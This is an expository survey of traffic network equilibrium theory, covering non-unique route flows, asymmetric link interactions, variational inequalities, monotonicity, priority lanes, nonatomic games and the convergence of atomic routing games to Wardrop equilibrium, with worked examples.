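| upper, then lower | $1-t$ |
| lower, then upper | $1-t$ |
| lower, then lower | $t$ |

At one extreme, all drivers stay on the side they started on, and at the other, all drivers cross over at the midpoint. These extremes and the cases between them are all Wardrop equilibria with the same link loads.

Braess wrote in 1968 that the solution is unique if every route contains at least one link whose cost is strictly increasing, but the four-link example meets that condition and has infinitely many solutions. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas (2009), in *Balancing Traffic in Networks*, found that later work commonly made the same mistake of assuming that strictly increasing costs give a single equilibrium. They showed that the equilibria form a convex polytope, a flat-sided body such as a segment or a polygon. Its dimension depends on the network's redundancy,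 a measure of how far some routes are linear combinations of others. The three routes in Braess's own network are linearly independent, so it has no redundancy and the flows of 2, 2 and 2 are the only solution.

This makes no difference to a planner who wants only the traffic on each road, but it matters for questions about who is on the road. In an example from Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025), in *Transportation Network Analysis*, 40 vehicles from one origin and 120 from another pass through a stretch with two alternative links, whose equilibrium loads are 40 and 120. Each group could have a link to itself, or both groups could split in the ratio 1 to 3. In the first case, closing the quieter link would put the whole burden on one neighbourhood. Emissions are similarly hard to estimate, because a cold engine pollutes more and a planner cannot tell from a link's load how many drivers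 have just set out.

The usual solution is to pick the most likely route flows. If drivers choose independently among equally quick routes, far more combinations of their choices produce an even mixture than a lopsided one. In the four-link example this gives $t = 1/2$. It also implies that drivers who face the same two alternatives split between them in the same ratio, whatever their origins and destinations. The Chicago regional network has over 93 million equally quick routes at equilibrium. Even after the loads and demands are known, more than 90 million numbers remain free, and this rule reduces them to 91. Boyles and colleagues concede that there has been little or no research on whether real drivers follow it.

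### When one link's load changes another link's cost

The engineer William Prager had already objected to separable costs in 1954, as Nagurney recounts. Stella Dafermos's *An Extended Traffic Assignment Model with Applications to Two-Way Traffic* (1971) gave the first extended model, in which the cost of a link may depend on all the loads in the network. Her example was a two-way street where each direction delays the other. To keep a potential, Dafermos had to assume that the delays are symmetric, meaning that one more car going north delays each southbound driver as much as one more car going south delays each northbound driver.

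Interacting costs cause trouble even on parallel links. Take three links in a ring, each slowed by its own load and half as much by the next link's:

$$c_1 = 2x_1 + x_2,\qquad c_2 = 2x_2 + x_3,\qquad c_3 = 2x_3 + x_1 .$$

With a demand of 1, the even split is the only equilibrium, and each link costs 1. If link 3 were empty, it would cost $x_1$, which is less than the cost of link 1 whenever link 1 carries traffic. So link 1 would have to be empty too. All the traffic would then be on link 2 at a cost of 2 while link 3 cost 0, which is not an equilibrium. The same argument rules out an empty link 1 or link 2. All three links are therefore in use at equal cost, and the three equations force equal loads.

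Yet these costs have no potential. If they had one, moving a little traffic from one link to another would change it by the amount moved times the difference in cost. Start with everyone on link 1 and move them gradually to link 2. When a share $s$ has moved, link 2 costs $2s$ and link 1 costs $2-s$, so the total change is

$$\int_0^1 \big(2s - (2 - s)\big)\,ds = -\tfrac12 .$$

Moving everyone from link 2 to link 3 changes the supposed potential by another $-1/2$, and so does moving them back to link 1. The loads are now the same as at the start, but the potential has dropped by $3/2$, which is impossible for a function of the loads.

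The second example has only two links, each slowed more by the other's traffic than by its own:

$$c_1 = x_1 + 2x_2,\qquad c_2 = 2x_1 + x_2 .$$

This example has a potential, $\tfrac12 x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2 + \tfrac12 x_2^2$, but with a demand of 1 it has three equilibria. If everyone takes link 1, it costs 1 and the empty link 2 costs 2, so nobody gains by switching. By symmetry, everyone taking link 2 is also an equilibrium. The third is the even split, where both links cost $3/2$, so each user's cost is 50% higher than in the other two. With separable, nondecreasing costs, all equilibria would have the same link costs.

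The even split is also unstable. If a few users switch from link 2 to link 1, link 1 will have the lower cost, and more users will follow. This happens because the potential, which equals $\tfrac12 + x_1x_2$ along the feasible loads, is largest at the even split and smallest when all users take the same link.

Road junctions can produce the same pattern. The lecture slides *Equilibrium with link interactions* describe 1,800 vehicles choosing between two routes, where traffic on the shorter route must give way to traffic on the longer one. The shorter route is quick when nearly everyone takes it, because there is hardly any traffic to give way to, but slow when many vehicles take the longer route, because gaps in that traffic become rare. This example also has three equilibria, only two of which are stable under small disturbances.

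### Why the ring needs three links

Two links cannot give an example without a potential, however lopsided their interaction, as long as demand is fixed. If the demand is $d$, the load on link 1 determines the load on link 2, so the only unknown is $x_1$, and

$$\int_0^{x_1} \big(c_1(z,\,d-z) - c_2(z,\,d-z)\big)\,dz$$

is a potential for any continuous costs. The feasible loads form a line segment, and the only way back to the starting point is to retrace one's steps, which undoes every change. With three links the feasible loads form a triangle, and traffic can go round it.

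For three parallel links with linear costs, the exact condition is easy to state. Write $m_{ij}$ for the rise in the cost of link $i$ when the load on link $j$ rises by one unit. A potential exists at fixed demand if and only if

$$m_{12} + m_{23} + m_{31} = m_{21} + m_{32} + m_{13},$$

so that the influences add up to the same total in both directions round the ring. In the example above the totals are 3 and 0.

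The two-link exemption no longer applies when demand is variable. Staying at home then acts as a third link, whose cost does not depend on road traffic and whose flow does not affect road costs. Four of the six influences between links are therefore zero, and the condition becomes $m_{12} = m_{21}$, which is Dafermos's symmetry.

### The variational inequality

Without a potential, equilibrium needs another description. Let $c_a(x)$ now stand for a cost that may depend on the whole list of loads. Feasible loads $x$ are a Wardrop equilibrium if and only if

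$$\sum_a c_a(x)\,(x'_a - x_a) \ge 0 \quad\text{for all feasible } x' .$$

This is the variational inequality used in the proof about the potential. The argument there held every cost fixed at its equilibrium value and compared total costs, so it works no matter what the costs depend on. Conversely, if the loads are not an equilibrium, some route with traffic on it costs more than another route between the same two points. Moving a little traffic to the other route lowers the total cost when costs are held fixed at their current values, so the inequality fails.

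Smith (1979), in *The existence, uniqueness and stability of traffic equilibria*, arrived at this formulation because delays at town junctions usually depend on the traffic on the intersecting roads. Dafermos (1980), in *Traffic Equilibrium and Variational Inequalities*, recognised Smith's condition as a variational inequality, a type of problem that mathematicians already had a theory for. She used that theory to prove existence, design an algorithm and estimate how fast it converges, all without assuming symmetry.

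An equilibrium exists whenever the costs are continuous. Subtracting the costs from feasible loads $x$ gives $x - c(x)$, which lowers the load most on the links with the highest costs. The result is usually not feasible, so we map $x$ to the feasible loads nearest to $x - c(x)$. This map is continuous, and the feasible set is closed, bounded and convex, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the map leaves at least one point unchanged. A point $x$ is unchanged exactly when no feasible direction $x' - x$ leads towards $x - c(x)$, which is the variational inequality.

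Several researchers reached results of this kind within two years, and Aashtiani and Magnanti compared their assumptions in *Equilibria on a Congested Transportation Network* (1980). Dafermos's existence proof needed differentiable, strongly monotone costs. Braess and Koch, in *On the Existence of Equilibria in Asymmetrical Multiclass-User Transportation Networks* (1979), dropped symmetry but kept a monotonicity condition. They and Smith also assumed that demand was fixed and that the cost of a route was the sum of its links' costs. Aashtiani and Magnanti removed both restrictions. In their model, demand between two places can depend on travel times across the whole network, so a shopper can choose between two centres according to which is easier to reach.

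### What symmetry does and what monotonicity does

The *Jacobian* of the costs is the matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is $\partial c_a/\partial x_b$. If it is symmetric at all loads, a potential exists, and here is one:

$$\Phi(x) = \int_0^1 \sum_b c_b(sx)\,x_b\,ds .$$

The integral adds up costs while all loads grow in proportion from zero to $x$. Its slope with respect to $x_a$ is

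$$\int_0^1 \Big( c_a(sx) + s\sum_b x_b\,\frac{\partial c_b}{\partial x_a}(sx) \Big)\,ds .$$

By symmetry, we can replace $\partial c_b/\partial x_a$ with $\partial c_a/\partial x_b$. The integrand is then the derivative of $s\,c_a(sx)$ with respect to $s$, so the integral equals $c_a(x)$, as a potential requires. Without symmetry, the answer would depend on the order in which the loads grew, as it did in the ring.

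Monotonicity is a separate matter. A cost map is *monotone* if

$$\sum_a \big(c_a(x) - c_a(x')\big)(x_a - x'_a) \ge 0$$

for all loads $x$ and $x'$, and strictly monotone if the sum is positive whenever the two differ. The uniqueness argument for separable costs carries over: if $x$ and $x'$ are both equilibria, this sum cannot be positive, so strictly monotone costs allow only one equilibrium. But when costs interact, some terms may be negative and only the total counts.

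In the ring, a change $v$ in the loads makes the sum

$$2(v_1^2 + v_2^2 + v_3^2) + v_1v_2 + v_2v_3 + v_3v_1 = \tfrac32\,(v_1^2+v_2^2+v_3^2) + \tfrac12\,(v_1+v_2+v_3)^2 .$$

This is at least $3/2$ times the squared distance, so the costs are strongly monotone. In the two-link example, moving flow $\delta$ from link 2 to link 1 lowers the cost of link 1 by $\delta$ and raises the cost of link 2 by $\delta$, so the sum of each link's flow change times its cost change is $-2\delta^2$.

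Differentiable costs are strictly monotone if their Jacobian $J$ satisfies $v^{\mathsf T} J v > 0$ for every nonzero $v$. The converse, which Boyles and colleagues also state, does not quite hold, because the Bureau of Public Roads formula is strictly increasing but has a slope of zero on an empty link. A simpler but rougher test compares each link's own slope with half the sum of the slopes by which other links affect it and it affects them, ignoring signs. If the link's own slope is larger for every link, the costs are strictly monotone. The ring passes this test, with 2 against 1, and the two-link example fails it, with 1 against 2.

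When the Jacobian is symmetric, the potential $\Phi$ exists and the Jacobian is its matrix of second derivatives, so costs are monotone exactly when $\Phi$ is convex. Separable, nondecreasing costs have a diagonal Jacobian with no negative entries, which makes the Jacobian symmetric and the costs monotone. The theory of 1956 therefore did not need to distinguish the two properties.

| Parallel links, fixed demand | Potential | Monotone | Equilibria |
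| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separable, strictly increasing | yes | yes | 1 |
| $x_1+2x_2$ and $2x_1+x_2$ | yes | no | 3 |
| Ring of three, $2x_i + x_{i+1}$ | no | yes | 1 |
| Ring of three, $x_i + 3x_{i+1}$ | no | no | 1 |

The last row shows that monotonicity is not necessary for uniqueness, though it is sufficient. No link of the ring in that row can be empty at equilibrium either, so the even split is again the only solution.

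### Cars, trucks and self-driving cars

Braess wrote in 1968 that, roughly speaking, the equilibrium comes from a minimisation because each driver delays the others as much as they delay him. He expected this symmetry to fail when cars and trucks share a road, and concluded that the equilibrium no longer comes from a minimisation when there is more than one kind of vehicle.

The standard way to model several kinds of vehicle, which Dafermos introduced in 1972, is to give each kind its own copy of the network and let the flow on one copy affect travel times on the others. If a truck takes up as much room as two cars, and both need a time of $x_{\text{car}} + 2x_{\text{truck}}$ to cover a road, then a truck delays each car by 2, while a car delays each truck by 1. These costs are not symmetric, and they are not monotone either. With 3 units of cars on one of two such roads and 2 units of trucks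 on the other, the times are 3 and 4. If the cars and trucks swap roads, the times become 4 and 3. Each road then contributes $-1$ to the sum that defines monotonicity, which would have to be nonnegative for the costs to be monotone.

Braess's conclusion does not account for a simple fix in this case, which is to multiply the trucks' cost by 2. No truck driver's choice changes, because the cost of every option doubles, but cars and trucks now add equally to each other's costs, and the costs are symmetric and monotone. The fix requires that a truck count as the same number of cars on every road. If a truck counts as two cars on flat roads and four on hills, no single multiplier makes the Jacobian symmetric.

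Mixing human-driven and self-driving cars raises the same problem, since self-driving cars can follow one another more closely. *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2018) uses a swap of this kind to show that the costs are in general not monotone, and finds that the game has no potential. *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State* (2019) uses Braess and Koch's theorem to show that an equilibrium still exists, but notes that the distribution of each kind of car over the roads need not be unique.

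### Computing without a potential

The Frank–Wolfe method moves traffic until $\Phi$ stops falling, so it too needs a replacement. One option is diagonalisation, which makes costs separable by freezing the influence of all other links at their current loads. The method solves the resulting problem, updates the frozen loads and repeats. In the first ring, with everyone on link 1 at the start, the loads go from $(1, 0, 0)$ to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, then to $(\tfrac14, \tfrac12, \tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac14, \tfrac38, \tfrac38)$, and converge to the even split. In the two-link example, the loads go from $(0.6, 0.4)$ to $(0.7, 0.3)$, $(0.9, 0.1)$ and finally $(1, 0)$. Which equilibrium the method finds depends on where it starts, and it will almost never find the fragile one.

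Solving each frozen problem completely can fail even with monotone costs. In a ring, the costs $2x_i + 3x_{i+1}$ are strictly monotone, but each round multiplies a small deviation from the even split by 1.5. Boyles and colleagues describe a version that moves only part of the way in each round, and state that it converges whenever costs are strictly monotone.

### Priority lanes

*Selfish routing games with priority lanes* (Li, Skopalik and Uetz, 2026) shows how much of this theory still holds when some users delay others without being delayed by them. In its model, every user chooses between regular service and paid priority service on each link. Priority users go first, so regular users wait for them and do not slow them down.

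Each link has a delay that grows linearly with the number of users who have already gone through, at a rate $a$ from a starting value $b$, and users of each kind reckon with the average delay for their kind. If $v$ is the priority load, $u$ the regular load and $\omega$ the fee, the costs are

$$c_V = \tfrac12 a v + b + \omega, \qquad c_R = a v + \tfrac12 a u + b .$$

One more priority user raises the regular cost by $a$, while one more regular user leaves the priority cost unchanged, so the Jacobian is as asymmetric as it could be. Li and colleagues explain why the usual existence proof does not help. A convex potential for the total load on each link still has a minimum, but the totals do not determine how each link's users divide between the two services, and different routes may require different divisions on the same link. They could not see how to turn the minimum into an equilibrium.

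The existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem. It assigns to each feasible flow the set of all flows that use only the cheapest routes at that flow's costs. This set is never empty, and it contains every weighted average of any two flows in it. If the costs approach a limit, any limit of flows in the corresponding sets belongs to the set at the limiting costs. Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to rules that return a set of points, then guarantees that some flow belongs to its own set. Everyone in that flow is on a cheapest route, so it is an equilibrium.

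Uniqueness holds for the total loads. Li and colleagues prove it with a variational inequality, and the monotonicity test confirms it in one line. If two equilibria differ by $\Delta v$ and $\Delta u$ on a link, that link contributes

$$\tfrac12 a\,(\Delta v)^2 + a\,\Delta v\,\Delta u + \tfrac12 a\,(\Delta u)^2 = \tfrac12 a\,(\Delta v + \Delta u)^2$$

to the sum. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the total load is the same in both. The division between priority and regular service can vary. On a single link with $a = 2$, $b = 0$, a fee of 1 and a demand of 1, both services cost $v + 1$ whatever the division. If nobody buys priority, everyone's cost is 1. If everyone buys it, nobody gets ahead of anyone, the average delay is still 1, and everyone has paid the fee on top.

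To make the total loads efficient, the fee on each link must equal the classical toll. In the two-road example with costs 1 and $x$, this is 1/2 on the second road. Half the traffic then uses that road, and all of it buys priority. If some users did not, the road would have a lower cost than the other one and would attract more traffic. The fee is voluntary, but at this equilibrium every user of the road pays it, as they would a toll.

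Charging the same fee on every link is much less effective. Li and colleagues construct a family of networks in which dividing traffic efficiently would save a quarter of the total cost, but the share that the best uniform fee can save shrinks towards zero as the networks grow.

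## 1973 to 1993: from finitely many players to a continuum

The models described so far let users differ in origin, destination and kind of vehicle, but assumed that users who matched in all three judged every route alike. In practice, one commuter will drive ten extra minutes to avoid a toll, and another will do the same to avoid a tunnel. Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, proved that an equilibrium exists even if no two users judge the routes alike. David Schmeidler, an Israeli economist, had come to the problem through a moonlighting job on a team that advised on transport in Tel Aviv, according to *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games* (2020), which he wrote with Cerreia-Vioglio and Maccheroni.

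### A different cost function for every user

In Schmeidler's nonatomic game the players are the points of the interval from 0 to 1. Each chooses one of finitely many actions, for instance one of the bridges into a city. Write $m_a$ for the share of players who choose action $a$, and $m$ for the whole list of shares. Player $t$ then has a cost $c_t(a, m)$ for action $a$, which may depend on all the shares. A list $m$ is an equilibrium if it arises from choices in which almost every player has picked an action that costs them least at $m$. ("Almost every" leaves out sets of players of total size zero, who cannot affect the shares.)

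The theorem requires costs to be continuous in $m$ and to satisfy a technical condition on how they vary from player to player. It does not require separable costs, a potential or monotonicity, but it does not guarantee uniqueness or give a way to compute an equilibrium. For example, the two links whose costs each rise more with the other's traffic than with their own satisfy the theorem's conditions and have three equilibria.

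In this example, each player has a different cost function. Player $t$ has cost $t$ on the first link, whatever its load, because some players live nearer to it than others. Every player has cost $x$ on the second link, where $x$ is that link's load. The players with $t$ above $x$ prefer the second link, and their share is $1-x$. In equilibrium this share equals the load, so $x = 1-x$ and the players divide at $t = 1/2$.

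John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium, but the players may have to randomise. Schmeidler showed that a game with a continuum of players has an equilibrium in pure actions, where no player randomises, if each player's cost depends only on their own action and the share of players choosing each action. If costs can also depend on who does what, an equilibrium in randomised actions still exists under suitable continuity conditions, but some games have no equilibrium in pure actions.

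### Rath's direct proof

One way to find a pure equilibrium is to find a randomised one and then turn the randomised choices into definite ones. Rath (1992), in *A Direct Proof of the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games*, proved existence without the randomised step for costs that depend on a player's own action and the average response of the others. Riascos Villegas and Torres-Martínez (2012), in *On the existence of pure strategy equilibria in large generalized games*, presented an extended version of the argument. Like the existence proof for priority lanes, the argument applies Kakutani's theorem to the players' lowest-cost choices. Each list of shares $m$ has a collection of lists that can result when every player chooses an action that costs them least at $m$. An equilibrium is a list that belongs to its own collection.

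Kakutani's theorem requires each collection to contain every weighted average of its members, and the continuum ensures that it does. Suppose that at $m$ two fifths of the players are indifferent between two bridges and the rest strictly prefer the second. Any fraction of the indifferent players can take the first bridge, so its share can be any number from 0 to 0.4. With a single indifferent driver, the share could take only two values, and Kakutani's theorem would not apply. Nash filled such gaps by letting the driver toss a coin. In a continuum, half the players can take each bridge, which gives the same shares as everyone tossing a coin. Robert Aumann had proved the general result in 1965, for sums over a continuum of arbitrary sets of options.

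Rath extended the proof to players who choose from a closed and bounded set of vectors, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, as long as costs depend on the average choice. If costs may depend on the whole distribution of choices, a pure-strategy equilibrium may not exist. *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games* (Khan, Rath and Sun, 1994) gives counterexamples showing that Schmeidler's limits on the size of the action sets cannot simply be dropped. This problem does not arise in a road network, because it has finitely many routes.

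### What a continuum takes for granted

Lloyd Shapley raised a different objection in conversation with Schmeidler in the early 1970s. The share of players on a bridge is defined only if the set of those players has a length, and many sets of points on a line have none. If players choose independently, their choices can leave the loads undefined. Requiring every such set to have a length is also strange, because it makes players who are close together on the line mostly behave alike.

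Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues avoid both difficulties by assigning a size to every set of players. These sizes are guaranteed to add up only for finitely many disjoint sets, and exact equilibria may not exist, though approximate equilibria always do. This seems a reasonable compromise for traffic, since nobody can measure travel times exactly.

The same paper weakens the requirement on what players know. In a *self-confirming* equilibrium, each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs only have to fit what that player observes. Suppose drivers split evenly between the two roads with costs 1 and $x$, and observe only their own travel time. Drivers on the first road see a cost of 1. If they believe that everyone else is on the second road, they expect a cost of 1 there as well, and nothing they see contradicts this. The even split, which Wardrop's condition rules out,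 can therefore persist because these drivers don't know that the second road is faster. Schmeidler defends the stronger condition for commuters on the grounds that traffic is much the same every day, so they have many chances to learn.

### Rosenthal's indivisible travellers

In the year of Schmeidler's theorem, Rosenthal (1973), in *The Network Equilibrium Problem in Integers*, objected to treating traffic as infinitely divisible when it consists of whole vehicles. Robert Rosenthal studied what is now known as the atomic unsplittable game: $n$ travellers each choose one route, and the cost of link $a$ to each of its $x_a$ users is $c_a(x_a)$, counting the user in question.This game always has a Nash equilibrium without randomising. Consider the sum

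$$\sum_a \sum_{k=1}^{x_a} c_a(k),$$

which is the Beckmann potential with steps in place of areas. When one traveller switches routes, each link they join adds the term $c_a(x_a+1)$, which is what they will pay there, and each link they leave removes the term $c_a(x_a)$, which is what they were paying. The sum changes by exactly the change in that traveller's cost. Where the sum is smallest, nobody can gain by switching. The proof does not even need costs to rise with load. It does need separability, so that a switch affects only the terms of the links joined and left.

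Unlike in the continuous case with nondecreasing costs, there can be other equilibria that do not minimise the sum, and Rosenthal gives an example. His second example shows how inaccurate the continuous model can be. Six travellers start at the same point and go to six different destinations. Each has their own direct route, which costs 40 times the square of its load, and an indirect route over a shared link that costs 7 plus its load. If travellers could divide themselves, each would send half by each route, so the shared link would have a load of 3 and both routes would cost 10. But the direct route costs a whole traveller 40 and the shared link costs at most 13, so all six take the shared link and its load is 6.

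The error comes from the size of the travellers. In this example, replacing each traveller with two half-sized vehicles is enough to remove it. One vehicle of each pair then takes the direct route, and the shared link has a load of 3, as in the continuous model.

Rosenthal's last example gives one player two vehicles. A dispatcher sends two taxis from A to C while another driver goes from A to B, and each vehicle can leave A by link 1 or by link 2. The total costs to the driver and the dispatcher are:

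| | Both taxis by link 1 | One taxi by each | Both taxis by link 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver by link 1 | 9 and 34 | 7 and 11 | 5 and 12 |
| Driver by link 2 | 0 and 30 | 6 and 15 | 7 and 14 |

If the driver takes link 1, the dispatcher does best to split the taxis. The driver then prefers link 2, so the dispatcher sends both taxis on link 2, and the driver goes back to link 1. No combination of routes is an equilibrium, even though every link's cost is separable. This is because the dispatcher cares about the delay that one taxi causes the other, which Rosenthal's sum does not account for.

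### Players who can divide their traffic

A telephone company or a haulage firm controls a lot of traffic and can divide it finely. Orda, Rom and Shimkin (1993), in *Competitive Routing in Multiuser Communication Networks*, studied the resulting atomic splittable game. Player $i$ has a demand $d_i$ and puts a load $x_a^i$ on link $a$, so the total load is $x_a = \sum_i x_a^i$. The player wants to minimise

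$$J_i = \sum_a x_a^i\,c_a(x_a).$$

Suppose the player adds a little traffic to link $a$ while the others stay as they are. The player's cost rises at the rate

$$\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial x_a^i} = c_a(x_a) + x_a^i\,c_a'(x_a).$$

This differs from the marginal cost behind the efficient toll only in the second term, which includes the delay to the player's own traffic on the link but not to anyone else's. For a player of size zero, the second term is zero and the equilibrium condition becomes Wardrop's. A player who controls all the traffic has $x_a^i = x_a$, and the second term becomes the efficient toll of Beckmann and colleagues. A player who has 30 per cent of the traffic on a link takes account of 30 per cent of the delay that extra traffic causes there.

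At a Nash equilibrium, each player uses only the routes with the lowest sum of these marginal costs. An equilibrium exists if the cost functions are nondecreasing and convex, because each player's problem is then convex and a standard extension of Nash's theorem applies.

However, there is usually no potential. Altman, Kamble and Borkar (2009), in *Convergence of population dynamics in symmetric routing games*, note that in general no equivalent optimisation problem exists for these games. This is because the players' effects on each other's marginal costs are not symmetric. When player $j$ adds traffic to a link, player $i$'s marginal cost there rises at the rate $c_a' + x_a^i c_a''$, but when player $i$ adds traffic, player $j$'s rises at the rate $c_a' + x_a^j c_a''$. These rates are equal only if the players have equal loads on the link or the cost function is a straight line. So even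 with separable link costs, the game can behave like the asymmetric networks of the 1970s.

Orda and colleagues nevertheless proved that the equilibrium on parallel links is unique under reasonable convexity conditions. Assume that a player's marginal cost on a link rises with both their own load and the total load. Suppose there were two equilibria, and consider the links whose total load is higher in the second. In each equilibrium, a player's marginal cost is the same on all the links they use.

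- If this number is no higher for a player in the second equilibrium, the player cannot have more traffic on any of the busier links, since the higher total load has already raised the marginal cost there.
- If it is higher, the player has at least as much traffic as before on all the other links. With a fixed demand, that leaves no more than before for the busier ones.

Either way, no player has increased their total traffic on the busier links, so the total load on those links cannot have risen. The argument depends on describing each player's situation by a single number, just as the common cost $L$ describes a Wardrop equilibrium on parallel links. Orda and colleagues found that the same convexity conditions do not guarantee uniqueness on general networks.

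### Pigou's links with n players

Take the two links with costs 1 and $x$ and a total demand of 1, and divide the demand equally among $n$ players. Let $y$ be the load that each puts on the second link. A player who uses both links must have the same marginal cost on each:

$$1 = x + y .$$

Adding this up over the $n$ players gives $n = nx + x$, so

$$x = \frac{n}{n+1}, \qquad y = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

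Each player has $1/n$ to send, so there is a little left for the first link, as assumed.

| Players | Load on the second link | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.778 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.813 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.917 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Continuum | 1 | 1 |

A single player reaches the optimum, because every delay falls on that player's own traffic. As $n$ grows, each player ignores more of the delay they cause, and the load approaches the Wardrop equilibrium.

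A formula from Altman, Combes and colleagues (2012), in *Routing Games in the many players regime*, puts this in a more general form. If $n$ identical players share one origin and one destination, on any network, the loads at equilibrium minimise

$$\frac1n\,T(x) + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\Phi(x),$$

where $T$ is total cost and $\Phi$ is the Beckmann potential. The slope of this function on link $a$ is $c_a + x_a c_a'/n$, which is a player's marginal cost when everyone has an equal share of the load. With one player only $T$ is left. With many players nearly all the weight is on $\Phi$, and since $T$ counts for less and less as $n$ grows, total cost at equilibrium can only rise or stay the same. Identical players therefore have a potential even when costs are curved, since their equal loads restore the missing symmetry.

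### The theorem of Haurie and Marcotte

Alain Haurie and Patrice Marcotte had already shown that convergence to the Wardrop equilibrium extends beyond two links in *On the Relationship Between Nash-Cournot and Wardrop Equilibria*, a 1983 report that the journal *Networks* published in 1985. The players are associated with origin–destination pairs and face demand functions at their destinations, as firms do in Cournot's model of competition. The theorem replaces each player in a fixed set with $n$ identical copies, each with $1/n$ of the original player's traffic. Under suitable assumptions, the total loads at the Nash equilibrium tend to those of a Wardrop equilibrium as $n$ grows.

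The proof compares variational inequalities, and it is easiest to follow with fixed demands. Let $X_a^i$ be the load that all the copies of player $i$ together put on link $a$. Identical copies behave identically, so each copy has a load of $X_a^i/n$ there. No copy can gain by moving traffic, and adding up this condition over the copies gives

$$\sum_a \Big( c_a(x_a) + \tfrac1n X_a^i\,c_a'(x_a) \Big)\,(Y_a^i - X_a^i) \ge 0$$

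for every other feasible division $Y^i$ of the same traffic. The loads are bounded, and so are the slopes if they are continuous, so the term with $1/n$ shrinks to nothing. Adding up over the original players and letting $n$ grow leaves

$$\sum_a c_a(x_a)\,(x'_a - x_a) \ge 0,$$

which is the variational inequality for a Wardrop equilibrium. If the cost functions are strictly increasing, there is only one set of equilibrium loads for the sequence to approach.

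The 1985 proof also assumed *diagonal strict convexity*, a condition due to J. B. Rosen that makes the players' marginal costs strictly monotone when taken together. Altman, Combes and colleagues call this condition very strong and show that it can fail in the common case where link costs are queue waiting times, which rise sharply as the load approaches capacity. With two players on two parallel links, it can fail if total demand exceeds the capacity of one link. Their 2012 proof avoids the condition by merging each player's copies into a single player with an altered cost function.

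They also prove that the Wardrop equilibrium is nearly an equilibrium of the finite game, in the sense that no player can gain much by leaving it. On Pigou's links the gain is easy to compute. With all the traffic on the second link, a player with a share of $1/n$ does best to move half of it to the first link, which lowers that player's cost by a fraction $1/(4n)$. With 100 players this is a quarter of one per cent. (Bounds of this kind for a much wider class of games came in the 2010s.)

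The players do not have to be equal copies. In *Large Routing Games*, Cominetti (2020) presents a version, from work with Scarsini, Schröder and Stier-Moses, in which players can have any sizes as long as the largest shrinks to zero. No player can put more than their whole demand on a link, so the extra term in the marginal cost still vanishes. This version still assumes that all players going between the same two places face the same link costs. A proof of convergence when every user has a different type came only in 2018.

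### Large players among small ones

Many networks have a few large players, such as haulage firms, and a crowd of small ones, such as private cars. Richman and Shimkin (2007), in *Topological Uniqueness of the Nash Equilibrium for Selfish Routing with Atomic Users*, credit the combined notion of equilibrium to Harker and to Boulogne and colleagues. The large players account for their effect on their own delays, while the small ones take the loads as given. Riascos Villegas and Torres-Martínez prove that an equilibrium exists under very general conditions. Only the large players need convex sets of options and suitably shaped objectives, because the continuum smooths out the choices of the small ones.

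Cheng Wan's *Coalitions in Nonatomic Network Congestion Games* (2012) studies what happens when some users of a parallel network form coalitions, each acting as one splittable player. On Pigou's links, let a coalition control a share $s$ of the traffic. The other users all take the second link, since its cost stays below 1. The coalition's marginal costs are equal when it puts half its traffic there too, so the load is $1 - s/2$. This gives the following average costs:

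| Share in the coalition | Cost to each independent user | Average cost in the coalition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Everyone gains from the coalition, but the users outside it gain more. Wan proved that this holds on parallel links in general, and that average travel time is higher in larger coalitions than in smaller ones. A member therefore does better by leaving, so it is hard to see how such a coalition would hold together without an outside authority. Wan also extended the limit theorem to the case where some coalitions keep their size while all the others shrink to zero. The equilibria then approach that of a game between the fixed coalitions and a continuum of users.

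These gains depend on the shape of the network. Catoni and Pallottino found examples on other networks where merging small users into large players makes the merged users worse off, even though merging gives them more control over the traffic.

### Many small players who cannot split

Igal Milchtaich's *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* (2000) studies *crowding games*, in which each player chooses one action and has a cost that depends on that action and rises with the number of others who choose it. Players may have different cost functions. In road terms, this is a parallel network with separable, user-specific costs, where each user chooses a single link.

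Games with finitely many players often have several equilibria, but with a continuum of players, the players' equilibrium costs are always unique. Suppose two equilibria had different loads. Between the first and the second, some users must have moved from a link whose load did not rise to one whose load did. In the first equilibrium, these users found the old link at least as good as the new one. In the second, the old link is no worse than before and the new one is strictly worse, so they would do better to switch back, which contradicts equilibrium. Milchtaich also proved that, apart from exceptional coincidences in the costs, there is only one way the individual users can divide among the links at equilibrium, and that the equilibria of a finite game approach this division when each player is replicated many times.

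In the general-network counterpart in Cominetti's lecture, user $i$ has an indivisible weight $w_i$. Rosenthal's sum guarantees an equilibrium in which no user randomises if the weights are equal, but such an equilibrium may not exist otherwise. As the largest weight shrinks to zero and the total demands converge, the expected loads approach a Wardrop equilibrium and the random variation in the loads vanishes. For example, if $n$ users of weight $10/n$ each toss a fair coin to choose between two identical links, the load on each link has mean 5 and standard deviation $5/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.16 with a thousand users.

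### Small because they are rarely there

A user can also be small in the sense of rarely being on the road. Cominetti and his co-authors consider users of weight 1 who each travel independently with a small probability $p_i$. For example, a driver leaving at ten past seven shares the road only with people who happen to be travelling at about the same time, a small fraction of those who might have been.

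Suppose a thousand users toss coins between the two identical links as before, but each is present with probability 1/100. The average load on each link is again 5. The standard deviation is now about 2.2, and having more users with smaller probabilities would not reduce it. In the limit the load has a Poisson distribution, the usual description of counts of many rare, independent events.

Users who are on the road still take up a whole unit of space. If $X$ is a Poisson variable with mean $x$, a user who takes link $a$ finds $X$ others there and expects to pay

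$$\tilde c_a(x) = \mathbb E\big[c_a(1 + X)\big].$$

In the limit, the expected loads are a Wardrop equilibrium for the costs $\tilde c_a$ instead of $c_a$. These costs are still separable and nondecreasing, so the 1956 minimisation applies to them unchanged.

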